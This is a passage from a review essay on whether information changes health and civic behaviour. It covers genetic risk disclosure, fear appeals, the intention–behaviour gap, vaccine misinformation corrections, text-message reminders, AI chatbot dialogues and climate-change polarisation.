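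The messenger trials gave the message to people whom the audience was already inclined to listen to, rather than trying to build trust in anyone. Finding such people takes weeks, while rebuilding an institution's reputation may take decades. The weak record of trust-building programmes is therefore no evidence against choosing messengers well. In the Alsan and Eichmeyer trial, the White doctor's admission of past wrongs came closest to institutional repair. It improved viewers' opinion of the message, but the researchers detected no effect on flu vaccination.

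Cumbria fits the same pattern. Over the years, farmers came to trust the union representatives and auctioneers they knew, local ministry officials, and scientists from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body whose staff lived in the area. The institute became known for speaking plainly and admitting what it did not know. Farmers helped the monitoring teams and went over the readings with them. Yet Nisbet reports that they deeply distrusted central government throughout. She worked on the official search for alternatives to the restrictions in the 1990s, so hers is partly an insider's account, but it is unflattering to the government.

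Trusted messengers can be scarce. Alsan and colleagues point out that Black men make up about 12% of American men but only 3% of male doctors, so most Black patients could not see a Black male doctor, as in the Oakland study, even if every clinic wanted to offer one. Laypeople are easier to find, so the finding on lay messengers is useful if it holds up.

The messenger also has to agree with the message, and the message has to be right. If the ministry had asked the most respected auctioneer in Cumbria to announce in June 1986 that the restrictions would last three weeks, more farmers would probably have believed it. But the restrictions lasted longer, and by August those farmers would have stopped trusting the auctioneer.

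## Disease-risk information and the gap between intention and behaviour

People who volunteer for a genetic test presumably trust whoever runs it and want to know the result. Because the result is about them, they can't easily assume that the danger applies only to somebody else. If facts about a danger are enough to make people protect themselves, the effect should appear in people who take these tests.

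Researchers disagreed about how people would respond to learning their genetic risk of disease. Some expected this information to motivate people more than an ordinary warning because it came from their own DNA. Others feared it would make people fatalistic, since many think genetic diseases are beyond their control. Still others expected little effect because other kinds of medical test had done little to change behaviour. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) pooled 18 trials. In each trial, some adults learned their genetic risk of a disease they could make less likely, such as lung cancer, type 2 diabetes or heart disease. The rest received a risk estimate that didn't use genetic information, or no estimate.

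| Behaviour | Trials | People | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 6 | 2,663 | odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Eating a healthier diet | 7 | 1,784 | *d* = 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 6 | 1,704 | *d* = −0.03 | −0.13 to 0.08 |
| Drinking less alcohol | 3 | 239 | *d* = 0.07 | −0.20 to 0.35 |
| Attending screening or a support programme | 2 | 891 | *d* = −0.04 | −0.20 to 0.11 |

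A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Every interval in the table includes the value for no effect, though the one for diet only just does.

The true effects may not all be zero. If 10 in 100 smokers would quit without a genetic test, the interval for smoking allows for between about 6.5 and 13 in 100 quitting with one. Three extra quitters per 100 would be worthwhile, so the trials don't rule out a useful effect on smoking. They leave very little room for a useful effect on physical activity, because even the top of that interval is less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect.

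The averages could also hide opposite reactions to good and bad news. Smokers who learn that they carry a risky gene variant might quit, while those who learn that they lack it might feel less need to. Hollands and colleagues therefore compared people who got bad news with people who got good news. Smokers who got bad news had 1.26 times the odds of quitting, but the confidence interval (0.81 to 1.97) included no difference. In the only one of six such comparisons to show a clear difference, people who learned that they carried a variant linked to Alzheimer's disease were more likely to report taking medication to reduce their risk. This may be because taking a pill is easier than starting to exercise, but one positive result in six could also be chance.

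Many of the trials were poor. Hollands and colleagues rated only four of the 18 as having a low risk of bias, and in ten the groups differed in more than whether they received genetic information. In one trial with a medium-sized effect, the smokers who received their genetic results also had telephone counselling. Small samples and unreliable self-reports can at least partly explain why the average effects are so close to zero, but a flaw like the added counselling can't, because it makes genetic information look more effective than it is.

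### Later genetic trials

Newer trials have mostly found the same. Halmesvaara, Lonna and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, randomly assigned 3,177 Finns to receive one of two estimates of their ten-year risk of diabetes and heart disease. One used ordinary factors such as weight, cholesterol and smoking. The other added a polygenic score, which combines the tiny effects of millions of genetic differences. About 11 weeks later, the two groups reported eating the same amount of fruit and vegetables and drinking about the same amount of alcohol. Their exercise differed by the equivalent of about ten minutes of moderate activity a week, well within what chance would produce. Of those given a genetic score, 9.0% had sought medical care because of their results, compared with 8.5% of the others.

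Only 1,200 of the Finns answered the first follow-up survey, and 471 completed the one about medical care. About 70% had a low risk of diabetes, so the news was mostly good. Everyone received a risk estimate and advice on how to live more healthily, so the trial tested what a genetic score adds to ordinary risk information, not whether risk information works at all.

Learning about disease risk doesn't seem to make people exercise more, even when their activity is measured more accurately. *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* describes a trial in which participants wore accelerometers, which record movement, and their activity did not change after they learned their clinical and genetic risks. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a review that included another trial with 1,607 people, found no evidence of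 better diet or more exercise.

Two trials are more encouraging. *Consumer Health Informatics to Advance Precision Prevention* summarises a melanoma trial with 948 participants. People who learned their genetic risk spent as much time exposed to ultraviolet light as before, but sunburn was 28% less common among them and women examined their skin more thoroughly. In *Behavioral and psychological impact of genome sequencing*, a pilot trial with about 200 patients, 48% of those who had their genomes sequenced reported changing at least one health behaviour within six months, compared with 36% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The effect on doctors was clearer. They recommended a change of lifestyle or medication to 23% of the sequenced patients and 12% of the others, so the information may have worked partly through doctors acting on it.

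Hollands and colleagues also mention older studies of families with a history of breast, ovarian or bowel cancer, in which people who carried a dangerous variant had more screening and preventive surgery. These studies weren't randomised, and people with several sick relatives might well have sought screening anyway. Still, booking a scan or an operation is a different kind of task from keeping to a different diet for thirty years.

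### Making people feel at risk

A genetic result may fail to change intentions or behaviour because the person who receives it feels no more at risk than before. The result may be reassuring, or it may be no surprise. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, removed this possibility by including only experiments that had made people feel more at risk. Some had raised people's estimates of how likely or how severe the harm was. Others had raised their worry, or the regret they expected to feel if they did nothing.

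In these experiments, intentions rose by 0.31 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.23. The behaviour effect means that about 59% of the treated people did more to protect themselves than the average untreated person. This is decent evidence that feeling at risk causes people to act, but that the effect is small. A public campaign should have a smaller effect still, because some campaigns fail to make anyone feel at risk, and the review excluded experiments that failed in this way.

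The effects were largest when an experiment also raised people's belief in both the efficacy of the action and their own ability to take it. Intentions then rose by 0.98 but behaviour by only 0.45, so the gap between them remained. These effects were about three times the average across all the experiments for intentions and about twice the average for behaviour. The effect on intentions is very large for psychology, but *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) lists only seven comparisons behind it.

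### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice, like a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested the effects of such messages with data from 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, and found an average effect of 0.29 on a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It found no circumstances in which fear appeals did harm, although critics have long argued that they backfire because frightened people look away or decide that the message is nonsense.

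They also did not find that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones. Messages worked better when they stressed that the danger was severe and applied to the reader. For example, one message from the 1980s stated that one woman in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and a more personal version added, "You also run that risk!" Messages also worked better when they recommended a one-time action. Messages that gave no assurance about the recommended action had weaker effects but did not backfire.

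The 0.29 includes attitudes, so it isn't an estimate of what people did. Bigsby and Albarracín left attitudes out and got almost the same figure, 0.31, from 158 comparisons. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two reviews share an author and many of the same experiments, and the second still mixes intentions with behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín cite an earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok that found an effect on behaviour alone of only 0.11 in eight comparisons, too small to distinguish from zero.

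The main finding is that frightening messages had a larger effect when they stated that the recommended action works (0.35) than when they did not (0.18). Telling people that they were able to carry out the action made no difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without).

This seems to contradict the 2014 review, in which confidence in one's own ability mattered a good deal. But the 2014 review selected experiments that had succeeded in raising people's confidence, while Bigsby and Albarracín recorded only what the messages contained. A smoker who has failed to quit five times may not believe a leaflet that tells him it will be easy. He is more likely to believe that nicotine patches work, because he has no such experience to contradict the claim. Bigsby and Albarracín's comparison is also mostly between different experiments, which varied in many other ways. Only 15 of the 84 manuscripts in their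 review described experiments that varied fear and efficacy information together.

The effect varied widely by topic. It was 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.27 for smoking, but only 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for the environment. The effect for the environment may be so small because people think one person's efforts can't do much. The figures for driving and the environment come from only six and eleven comparisons, though, and about half of all the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22.

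### How much behaviour follows from intention

Most of this research assumes that a warning works by making people intend to act. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, tested whether strengthening people's intentions changes their behaviour. Earlier studies had mostly compared people's intentions with what they did later, and a habit such as running every morning could explain both. Webb and Sheeran instead analysed 47 experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36.

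Each of these figures compares the averages of two groups, and intentions and behaviour are measured on different scales. The effect on behaviour is just over half the effect on intentions, but this doesn't mean that just over half of the people who formed an intention acted on it. The effect of 0.36 on behaviour means that about 64% of the treated people did better than the average untreated person. For intentions, the figure is about 75%.

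Nor can changes in intention explain the whole 0.36 improvement in behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that barely changed intentions (0.07), and that behaviour in these still improved by 0.20. The treatments must have worked partly in other ways, perhaps by teaching a skill or building confidence. If the two sets of experiments were otherwise alike, an extra change of 0.59 in intention produced an extra change of 0.16 in behaviour, about a quarter as much. The sets probably differed in other ways, so this is only a rough guide. But intentions do seem to matter, because the experiments that raised them most also tended to change behaviour most (a correlation of 0.57).

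Selecting the 47 experiments by their success also probably makes the 0.66 too high, because an experiment can succeed partly by luck, for instance if unusually keen people happen to end up in the treated group. That would make the gap look wider than it is, since chance differences in questionnaire answers need not carry over into behaviour. An ordinary campaign will probably change intentions less. Conner and Norman cite a review of 70 programmes in which intentions rose by only 0.34.

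Two later reviews repeated the test for exercise and diet. In 11 experiments on exercise, Rhodes and Dickau found an effect of 0.45 on intentions but only 0.15 on behaviour, which they called "trivial". *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found larger effects, of 0.64 on intentions and 0.41 on behaviour. The effect on behaviour was 0.59 for healthy eating but only 0.29 for physical activity, so both reviews suggest that exercise is especially hard to change.

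| What the experiments had done | Source | Effect on intentions | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made people feel more at risk | Sheeran, Harris and Epton | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Also raised both efficacy beliefs | Sheeran, Harris and Epton | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Strengthened intentions | Webb and Sheeran | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Barely changed intentions | Conner and Norman | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Strengthened intentions to exercise | Rhodes and Dickau | 0.45 | 0.15 |
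| Strengthened intentions to exercise or eat well | McDermott and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.41 |

McDermott and colleagues also compared the techniques that programmes used. Programmes that told people about the general consequences of their behaviour raised intentions more than others did, but no technique was reliably associated with a larger change in behaviour. One would expect this if information helps people make a decision but not carry it out. The evidence is weak, however, because the review covered only 29 programmes, and each used about five techniques at once.

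Conner and Norman conclude that attitudes and intentions cause behaviour, but that medium-sized changes in them produce only small changes in what people do. They find this less disappointing than it sounds because other methods have no better record. They also note that most of the research is about health, so the size of the effect may differ for political or environmental behaviour.

Their review gives another reason why facts may have little effect. Psychologists distinguish between thinking that an activity is good for you and expecting to enjoy it. When researchers measured both, expected enjoyment predicted whether people changed their behaviour, while belief in the benefits added almost nothing to the prediction. Most people who read a leaflet about heart disease already know that running is healthy, and the leaflet can't easily make running enjoyable.

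Written information does sometimes change behaviour. Conner and Norman describe a trial of a booklet for female students who used sunbeds. A month later, those who had received it had a less favourable view of indoor tanning, and after six months they were doing less of it. In another trial, British students who received messages about binge drinking shortly before starting university reported less of it over their first six months there. Their drinking may have been easier to influence because they had not yet settled into university life.

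### Why people do not do what they intend

In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) attribute the gap mostly to people failing to do what they intended, rather than doing things they never meant to do. Psychologists call people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers". More persuasion can do little for them, since they already agree with the message.

Some people who intend to act forget to do so. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do what they had intended after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when they also had to attend to something else. A householder who reads about radon over breakfast has to remember to call a contractor when the office opens. Other people remember but put the task off, or fail to prepare for it, like someone who firmly intends to use a condom but hasn't bought one.

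Habit is harder to overcome. When people often do something in the same surroundings, the surroundings start to prompt it without a conscious decision. Webb and Sheeran found that stronger intentions changed behaviour less under these conditions. Other reviews have similar findings. Fear appeals work better for one-off actions, and Conner and Norman cite a review in which better attitudes had less effect on frequent behaviours such as diet than on infrequent ones such as cancer screening. The genetic trials mostly targeted everyday behaviours, which probably helps to explain their poor results. Texting while driving is also a repeated behaviour in familiar surroundings, since drivers receive messages on the same phone in the same car several times a week.

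Competing goals can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb report an experiment in which participants who intended to drive safely drove less safely after researchers subtly prompted them to think about moving fast. Someone may want both to exercise more and to spend the evening with her children, and learning about heart disease won't give her more time. Worry can also get in the way. In one study, people who felt anxious about a first psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even if they strongly intended to go. A frightening message could therefore strengthen an intention and also make it harder to carry out.

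Many intentions don't last long enough to affect behaviour. Conner and Norman report one study in which the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed the same over time and 0.27 among people whose intentions kept shifting. A review of research on exercise also found that stability was the factor that most consistently strengthened the link. A survey taken just after people see a warning will count many intentions that are gone by the end of the week.

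The remaining obstacles are practical. People are less likely to carry out an intention when it takes more money, time, skill or help from others. This probably explains why the link between intention and healthy behaviour is weaker in deprived groups. Two people may read the same leaflet and become equally determined to eat better, but one lives near a good market and finishes work at five, while the other works nights and has no kitchen of his own. A campaign that persuades both equally could still widen the difference in their health.

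### What helps people to act on their intentions

One simple way to strengthen the link between intention and behaviour is to ask people how much they would regret not acting. Conner and Norman cite studies in which this worked for cervical screening and for visits to a sports centre. In other experiments, people changed their behaviour more after researchers encouraged them to put one goal ahead of others. Many other possible methods are untested. For example, stable intentions predict behaviour well, but researchers have rarely tested the effect of making people's intentions more stable.

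Keeping a record of progress also helps, according to Sheeran and Webb, perhaps because it reminds people of the goal and shows them when they are falling behind. Many people avoid it for the same reason, and don't check their bank balance or write down what they eat. McDermott and colleagues, however, found that programmes that gave people feedback on their performance changed behaviour less than those that did not. Feedback may discourage people who are doing badly, though with so few programmes, something else they had in common could also explain the result.

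If–then plans deal with forgetting and delay more directly. The person decides in advance when and where to act, in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". A householder who intends to install a radon fan might decide, "If I have finished breakfast on Saturday, then I will phone the contractor." Breakfast then reminds her to phone, and she no longer has to choose a moment, which is when people tend to put things off. Conner and Norman class such plans with methods that bring an existing intention to mind rather than change its strength, so a plan is of little use to someone who doesn't want a fan.

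In the invented county, 150 of the 300 householders who intended to install a fan after reading the letter did not. Suppose that 70 of them forgot or kept putting it off, 50 couldn't afford it and 30 changed their minds. If the county added a few lines at the bottom of the letter for an if–then plan, and this worked for half of the 70, 35 more householders would install fans, for a total of 185.

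Real programmes may gain less from planning. It was the most common technique in the review by McDermott and colleagues, and the programmes that used it did not reliably change behaviour more than the others. However, the review counted any detailed plan, not just those in the if–then form, and it concerned diet and exercise, which people have to keep up for years. Getting a fan takes only one phone call and one visit, so a plan has a better chance of working. A plan would not help the 50 householders who couldn't afford the fan.

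## Correcting beliefs about vaccines

Some people refuse protection because they believe something false. A parent who thinks that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism has a reason to refuse it, and the information deficit model predicts that she will accept the vaccine once she learns that it doesn't cause autism. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,759 American parents in the summer of 2011 (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014).

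The parents first answered questions about their attitudes to vaccines. About 12 days later, a computer randomly assigned each parent to one of five groups. One group read a correction explaining that there is no evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Its text came almost word for word from the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Another group read about the symptoms and complications of the three diseases the vaccine prevents. A third read a mother's account of her baby's stay in hospital with measles, and a fourth saw pictures of sick children. The control group read about feeding birds.

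The correction roughly halved the odds of parents agreeing that "some vaccines cause autism in healthy children" (an odds ratio of 0.55). Among the third of parents who had been least favourable to vaccines, the estimated share who strongly agreed fell from 8.9% to 5.1%, but the share who said they were "very likely" to give a future child the MMR vaccine also fell, from 70% to 45%. The correction had no reliable effect on the intentions of the other parents, nearly all of whom already meant to vaccinate.

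None of the other messages increased parents' intention to vaccinate either, and the two most emotional ones seem to have made parents more afraid of the vaccine. Among the parents least favourable to vaccines, 13.8% of those who read the mother's story thought serious side effects were very likely, compared with 7.7% in the control group. The pictures of sick children increased belief that the vaccine causes autism, although they didn't mention autism.

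Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the reluctant parents defended their opinion of vaccines by thinking of other objections. This would be motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits one's prior views or group loyalties. The guess is plausible, but the trial didn't record what the parents were thinking. The team had also predicted that the correction would strengthen the false belief in this group, but it did not.

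The fall in intentions comes from a small part of the sample. The least favourable third had 678 parents split across five groups, so the drop from 70% to 45% compares two groups of roughly 135 parents each. The question was also about a hypothetical child, and the study did not measure whether any real child missed a vaccine.

### Whether corrections backfire

The trial became a standard example of a "backfire effect", in which a correction makes matters worse. Researchers have struggled to replicate such effects. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and found none that strengthened the false belief. This is good evidence about beliefs, but not about intentions to vaccinate, which fell among the trial's reluctant parents even as their beliefs became more accurate.

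Later vaccine studies had mixed results. Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, also gave parents either a correction about MMR and autism or a passage about feeding birds. Among their 585 parents, the correction reduced worry about serious side effects but not belief in the link with autism, the reverse of what the 2014 trial found. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (2017) tested three strategies, including a booklet that set ten myths beside ten facts and a visual comparison of the harms of measles with those of the vaccine, and reports that all three failed.

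Corrections are much more likely to have little effect than to backfire, so health agencies can keep answering false claims but shouldn't expect many more vaccinations as a result. The 2014 result is still a good reason to test a message on reluctant people before sending it out, and to ask them about more than the belief it corrects.

### What happens to vaccination rates

Most research on vaccine misinformation measures only beliefs and intentions. A systematic review summarised by The Communication Initiative found no study that had directly measured the effect on vaccinations. *Behavioural interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy driven by misinformation on social media* (Ruggeri et al., 2024) describes the evidence on countering such misinformation as limited.

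For vaccination itself, Albarracín and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with an odds ratio of 1.04 for giving people information and 0.94 for correcting misinformation. They list it as unpublished and give no confidence intervals, so the figures don't show how large an effect the trials could have missed. It appears to be the meta-analysis that Liu, Durantini, Albarracín and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2024. According to *Meta-Analysis Pinpoints What Vaccination Intervention Strategies Different Countries Should Adopt*, a news release from Albarracín's own institution, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, it covered 88 randomised trials with about 1.6 million people in 17 countries. Neither information nor correction had a detectable effect, whereas programmes that improved access, for instance by bringing vaccines to homes and workplaces, tripled the odds of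 vaccination.

Davies, Davies and colleagues (2025) found more favourable results for information in a larger review, *Recipient-focused interventions to increase vaccine uptake in high and upper-middle income countries*. They pooled 223 trials and found an odds ratio of 1.33 for education, with an interval that clearly excludes no effect. They criticise the 2024 meta-analysis for a basic search that missed many trials. Their network meta-analysis also uses indirect comparisons. For example, if some trials have compared leaflets with doing nothing and others have compared reminders with doing nothing, it can estimate how leaflets compare with reminders.

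A programme that counts as "education" may include a leaflet, a conversation with a nurse and a phone number for appointments. To separate the effects of these components, the same team coded the content of 237 trials and estimated what each component adds to an otherwise identical programme (*Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake*, Davies, Davies and colleagues, 2026). Information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness added little, and possibly nothing.

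The last column of the table shows what each odds ratio would mean in a population where 20% of people would otherwise be vaccinated.

| What people received | Source | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Share vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Albarracín and colleagues | 1.04 (not given) | 21% |
| Correction of misinformation | Albarracín and colleagues | 0.94 (not given) | 19% |
| Education | Davies and colleagues (2025) | 1.33 (1.19–1.49) | 25% |
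| Reminders | Davies and colleagues (2025) | 1.36 (1.22–1.50) | 25% |
| Easier access | Davies and colleagues (2025) | 1.74 (1.35–2.26) | 30% |
| Incentives or help with costs | Davies and colleagues (2025) | 1.87 (1.47–2.40) | 32% |
| Added information on safety and effectiveness | Davies and colleagues (2026) | 1.09 (0.97–1.22) | 21% |
| Added help with making an appointment | Davies and colleagues (2026) | 1.24 (1.01–1.52) | 24% |
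| Added times or places for vaccination | Davies and colleagues (2026) | 1.49 (1.26–1.77) | 27% |

The figures of 1.33 and 1.09 don't conflict, because they measure different things. Education programmes as a whole do seem to raise vaccination, but much of the effect may come from what accompanies the facts. In the 2026 analysis, programmes were more effective with human contact (1.31) and with motivational interviewing (1.57), a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for and against a change.

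Effects also vary widely around these averages. The spread reported in the 2025 review implies that the true odds ratios of most education programmes are between about 0.6 and 3, so some probably do harm and a few work very well. Effects were smaller in the larger trials, perhaps because programmes in small trials can be more intensive, or because journals seldom publish small trials that fail. Information about the danger of the disease seemed to reduce vaccination slightly in trials before 2020 and to increase it afterwards. The team suggests that this changed because COVID-19 had made people feel more threatened by disease in general.

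*Interventions Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in the WHO European Region* (2026), a review of 59 experimental studies, concluded that programmes aimed at information and motivation were generally the most effective. But it counted stronger intentions to get vaccinated, as well as actual vaccinations, as signs of effectiveness, and it rated only 14 of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

### Reminders, reserved doses and easier appointments

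Large text-message trials can compare facts with reminders more directly, because both groups come from the same patients and researchers check medical records afterwards. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Dai, Saccardo and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 93,354 mostly elderly patients of UCLA Health, a hospital and clinic network in Los Angeles, who had just been invited to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Four in five then got a text with a link for booking an appointment.

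Of the patients who got no text message, 13.9% had a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks. The text raised this by 3.6 percentage points, but vaccinations anywhere rose by only 2.1 points, so some of these patients would otherwise have been vaccinated elsewhere. A version telling patients that a vaccine had "just been made available" to them and to "claim your dose" did better than the plain text by 1.1 points.

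Half of the texts also linked to a two-minute video designed to correct common misconceptions about the vaccine. The video did not detectably increase appointments or vaccinations. When the researchers showed the same messages to 3,181 people online and asked about their intentions, the video raised intentions slightly and "claim your dose" did not, the reverse of their effects on actual behavior.

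However, the trial is a better test of offering a video than of watching one, because fewer than 21% of the patients who got the link opened it, whereas the online participants had to watch. If the video had raised vaccination by two percentage points among those who saw it, the rate among everyone who got the link would have risen by only about 0.4 points, which even a trial this large could easily miss.

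In two later trials, texts that included or linked to facts about boosters still did no better than plain reminders. Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, wrote messages to correct misunderstandings about COVID-19 boosters, such as who was eligible and how the new booster differed from earlier doses. The messages raised intentions to get a booster in an online experiment, but among UCLA Health patients they did no better than a simple reminder. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, tested eight kinds of text on 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. A plain reminder raised booster vaccinations within 30 days by 1.01 percentage points, from about 5%. A reminder with a link to the CDC's facts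 and a phone number for reaching a pharmacist raised them by 0.95 points.

The CVS trial also challenges the case for improving access. One of the eight texts offered a free ride to the pharmacy and back, and both behavioural scientists and laypeople had expected it to do best. It did no better than the plain reminder (0.97 points). Better access helps when it removes an obstacle people face, and presumably few people in the trial lacked transport, since all of them had already managed to get their first COVID-19 vaccines. The most effective text suggested a particular day, time and pharmacy, based on the customer's last vaccination, and gained 1.20 points.

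Telling people that a dose is reserved for them has a less certain effect than the UCLA result suggests. Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, sent such a text about flu vaccines in a trial with 11,188 patients. It increased vaccination compared with no message, but not reliably compared with a message that vaccines were available. In *Effect of Text Message Reminders and Vaccine Reservations on Adherence* (Patel, Fogel and colleagues, 2022), health workers whose employer required COVID-19 vaccination received texts with a reserved date. After two weeks, their compliance rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than the control group's. After four weeks, with the deadline close, there was no longer a gap.

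The exact wording of a message may matter less than receiving one at all. *A guide to megastudies* describes a trial in which nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers received either one of 22 texts about flu vaccination or no text, and all 22 did better than no text. *Interventions to Improve Vaccination Uptake Among Adults* (2025) found no effect of message reminders, but it rates most of its evidence as low-certainty, and trials with hundreds of thousands of people deserve more weight.

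Reminding people that a vaccine is available doesn't address a belief that it is dangerous. In the first UCLA trial, the text reminder worked better, by 2.3 points, for patients who had recently had a flu vaccine, probably because they were already willing and only needed a prompt.

Correcting a belief can sometimes raise vaccination rates. Saccardo and colleagues describe a Czech experiment in which researchers told people how strongly doctors supported the COVID-19 vaccines. Many had underestimated that support, and more of those who received the message got vaccinated. The comparison group received no message, so part of the effect may have come from being reminded about vaccination. The correction also differed from most others because it was about the opinions of doctors people might consult rather than the biology of the vaccine.

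### Conversations with an AI model

A page about autism doesn't help a parent whose real worry is that her baby will get too many vaccines at once. A conversation can address that worry, but few health services could afford millions of conversations before AI models made them cheap.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) gave strong evidence that facts can change firmly held beliefs. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the theory. Others talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The difference was still there two months later.

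This finding suggests that people who hold such beliefs can respond to evidence. Earlier corrections may have failed partly because they addressed the wrong point. But the experiment measured belief in conspiracy theories, and it compared the intervention only with an unrelated chat, so it can't show whether a good written answer would have worked as well.

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging*. They recruited 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Three minutes with a chatbot raised parents' intentions by about 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no message. Official health material raised intentions at least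 as much, and its effect was still visible after 45 days, while the chatbots' effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up.

The most encouraging trial on vaccination itself comes from China. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake among middle school girls* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of unvaccinated girls. Over two weeks, about 7% of the parents who could use a chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with about 2% of the others. This difference of about five percentage points is larger than the gain from most text reminders. However, the outcome counts bookings as well as vaccinations. The other parents also got no leaflet or reminder in place of the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from answering doubts and how much from bringing the vaccine to parents' attention.

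A tailored answer can correct the belief that a person names, and this may change her mind if her refusal depends on that belief, but often her refusal doesn't depend on it. In the control group of the 2014 trial, about 30% of the parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines were less than "very likely" to vaccinate a future child, but only 9% strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism. Although others may have half believed it, a perfect answer about autism would probably have left many of the reluctant parents as reluctant as before. A chatbot could help them only if they told it about their other concerns.

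## Climate change knowledge, political division and action

Being wrong about climate change does a person almost no harm, because no single person's opinion affects the climate, but disagreeing with friends about it may do them considerable harm. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, suggested that this is why Americans who know more science don't worry more about the climate. Vaccination is different, because a parent who wrongly refuses a vaccine may see her own child fall ill.

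The team surveyed 1,540 US adults, a nationally representative sample, who rated the risk of climate change from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The respondents took a science quiz much like those in the national surveys of scientific knowledge. They also solved fourteen word problems that tested numeracy, the ability to use numbers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. (The ball costs 5 cents, though most people think of 10 first.)

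People who scored higher on science literacy and numeracy were very slightly less concerned about climate change (correlations of −0.05 and −0.09, respectively). If people underrate climate change because the science is hard, higher scorers should have been more concerned.

People's values predicted their concern far better. Respondents who favoured social rank and disliked government interference rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, compared with 7.4 among those who favoured equality and collective action. Higher scores went with slightly more concern in the second group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the first (−0.12). The two groups therefore differed most among the people best equipped to follow the science. The team found the same pattern for nuclear power.

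The gap does widen, but only slightly. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about three points, the gap, which already exceeds four points, is about 0.6 points wider among people who score one standard deviation higher on the quiz. The quiz covered physics and biology rather than the climate, so the survey can't show what would happen if people learned more about climate change.

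### Motivated reasoning or different starting points

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to motivated reasoning. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Both benefit personally from believing what the people around them believe. Scientific training helps them defend those beliefs, because someone who is good with numbers can find more evidence for his own side and more flaws in the evidence against it. The team called this explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

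A rival explanation is that people could diverge without any such motive. Suppose two people are each 50% sure that humans are causing most of the warming, and both read a report concluding that they are. One trusts climate scientists and thinks they would be nine times as likely to write the report if its conclusion were true as if it were false, so she should now be 90% sure. The other thinks they would be equally likely to write it either way, so he should stay at 50%. Both would be reasoning correctly from their beliefs about the source. People who read a lot also read more from the sources they trust, so in a country where people trust different sources, the best-read people could end up disagreeing the most.

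A single survey can't separate these explanations. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* reports an experiment that tried to, by asking people to interpret a table of figures. Some were told that the figures came from a skin cream trial, and others that the same figures came from a study of a gun ban. More numerate people interpreted the skin cream figures better, but they were more politically divided over the gun ban figures than less numerate people were. Later replications have not always found the most numerate people to be the most divided. The experiment also does not rule out the rival explanation, because people with good reason to doubt a result should check it more carefully, and numerate people are better at checking.

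The general pattern has held up somewhat better, and it is consistent with the absent or negative links that Sturgis and colleagues note among conservatives on contested topics. The reason for the pattern is still unsettled.

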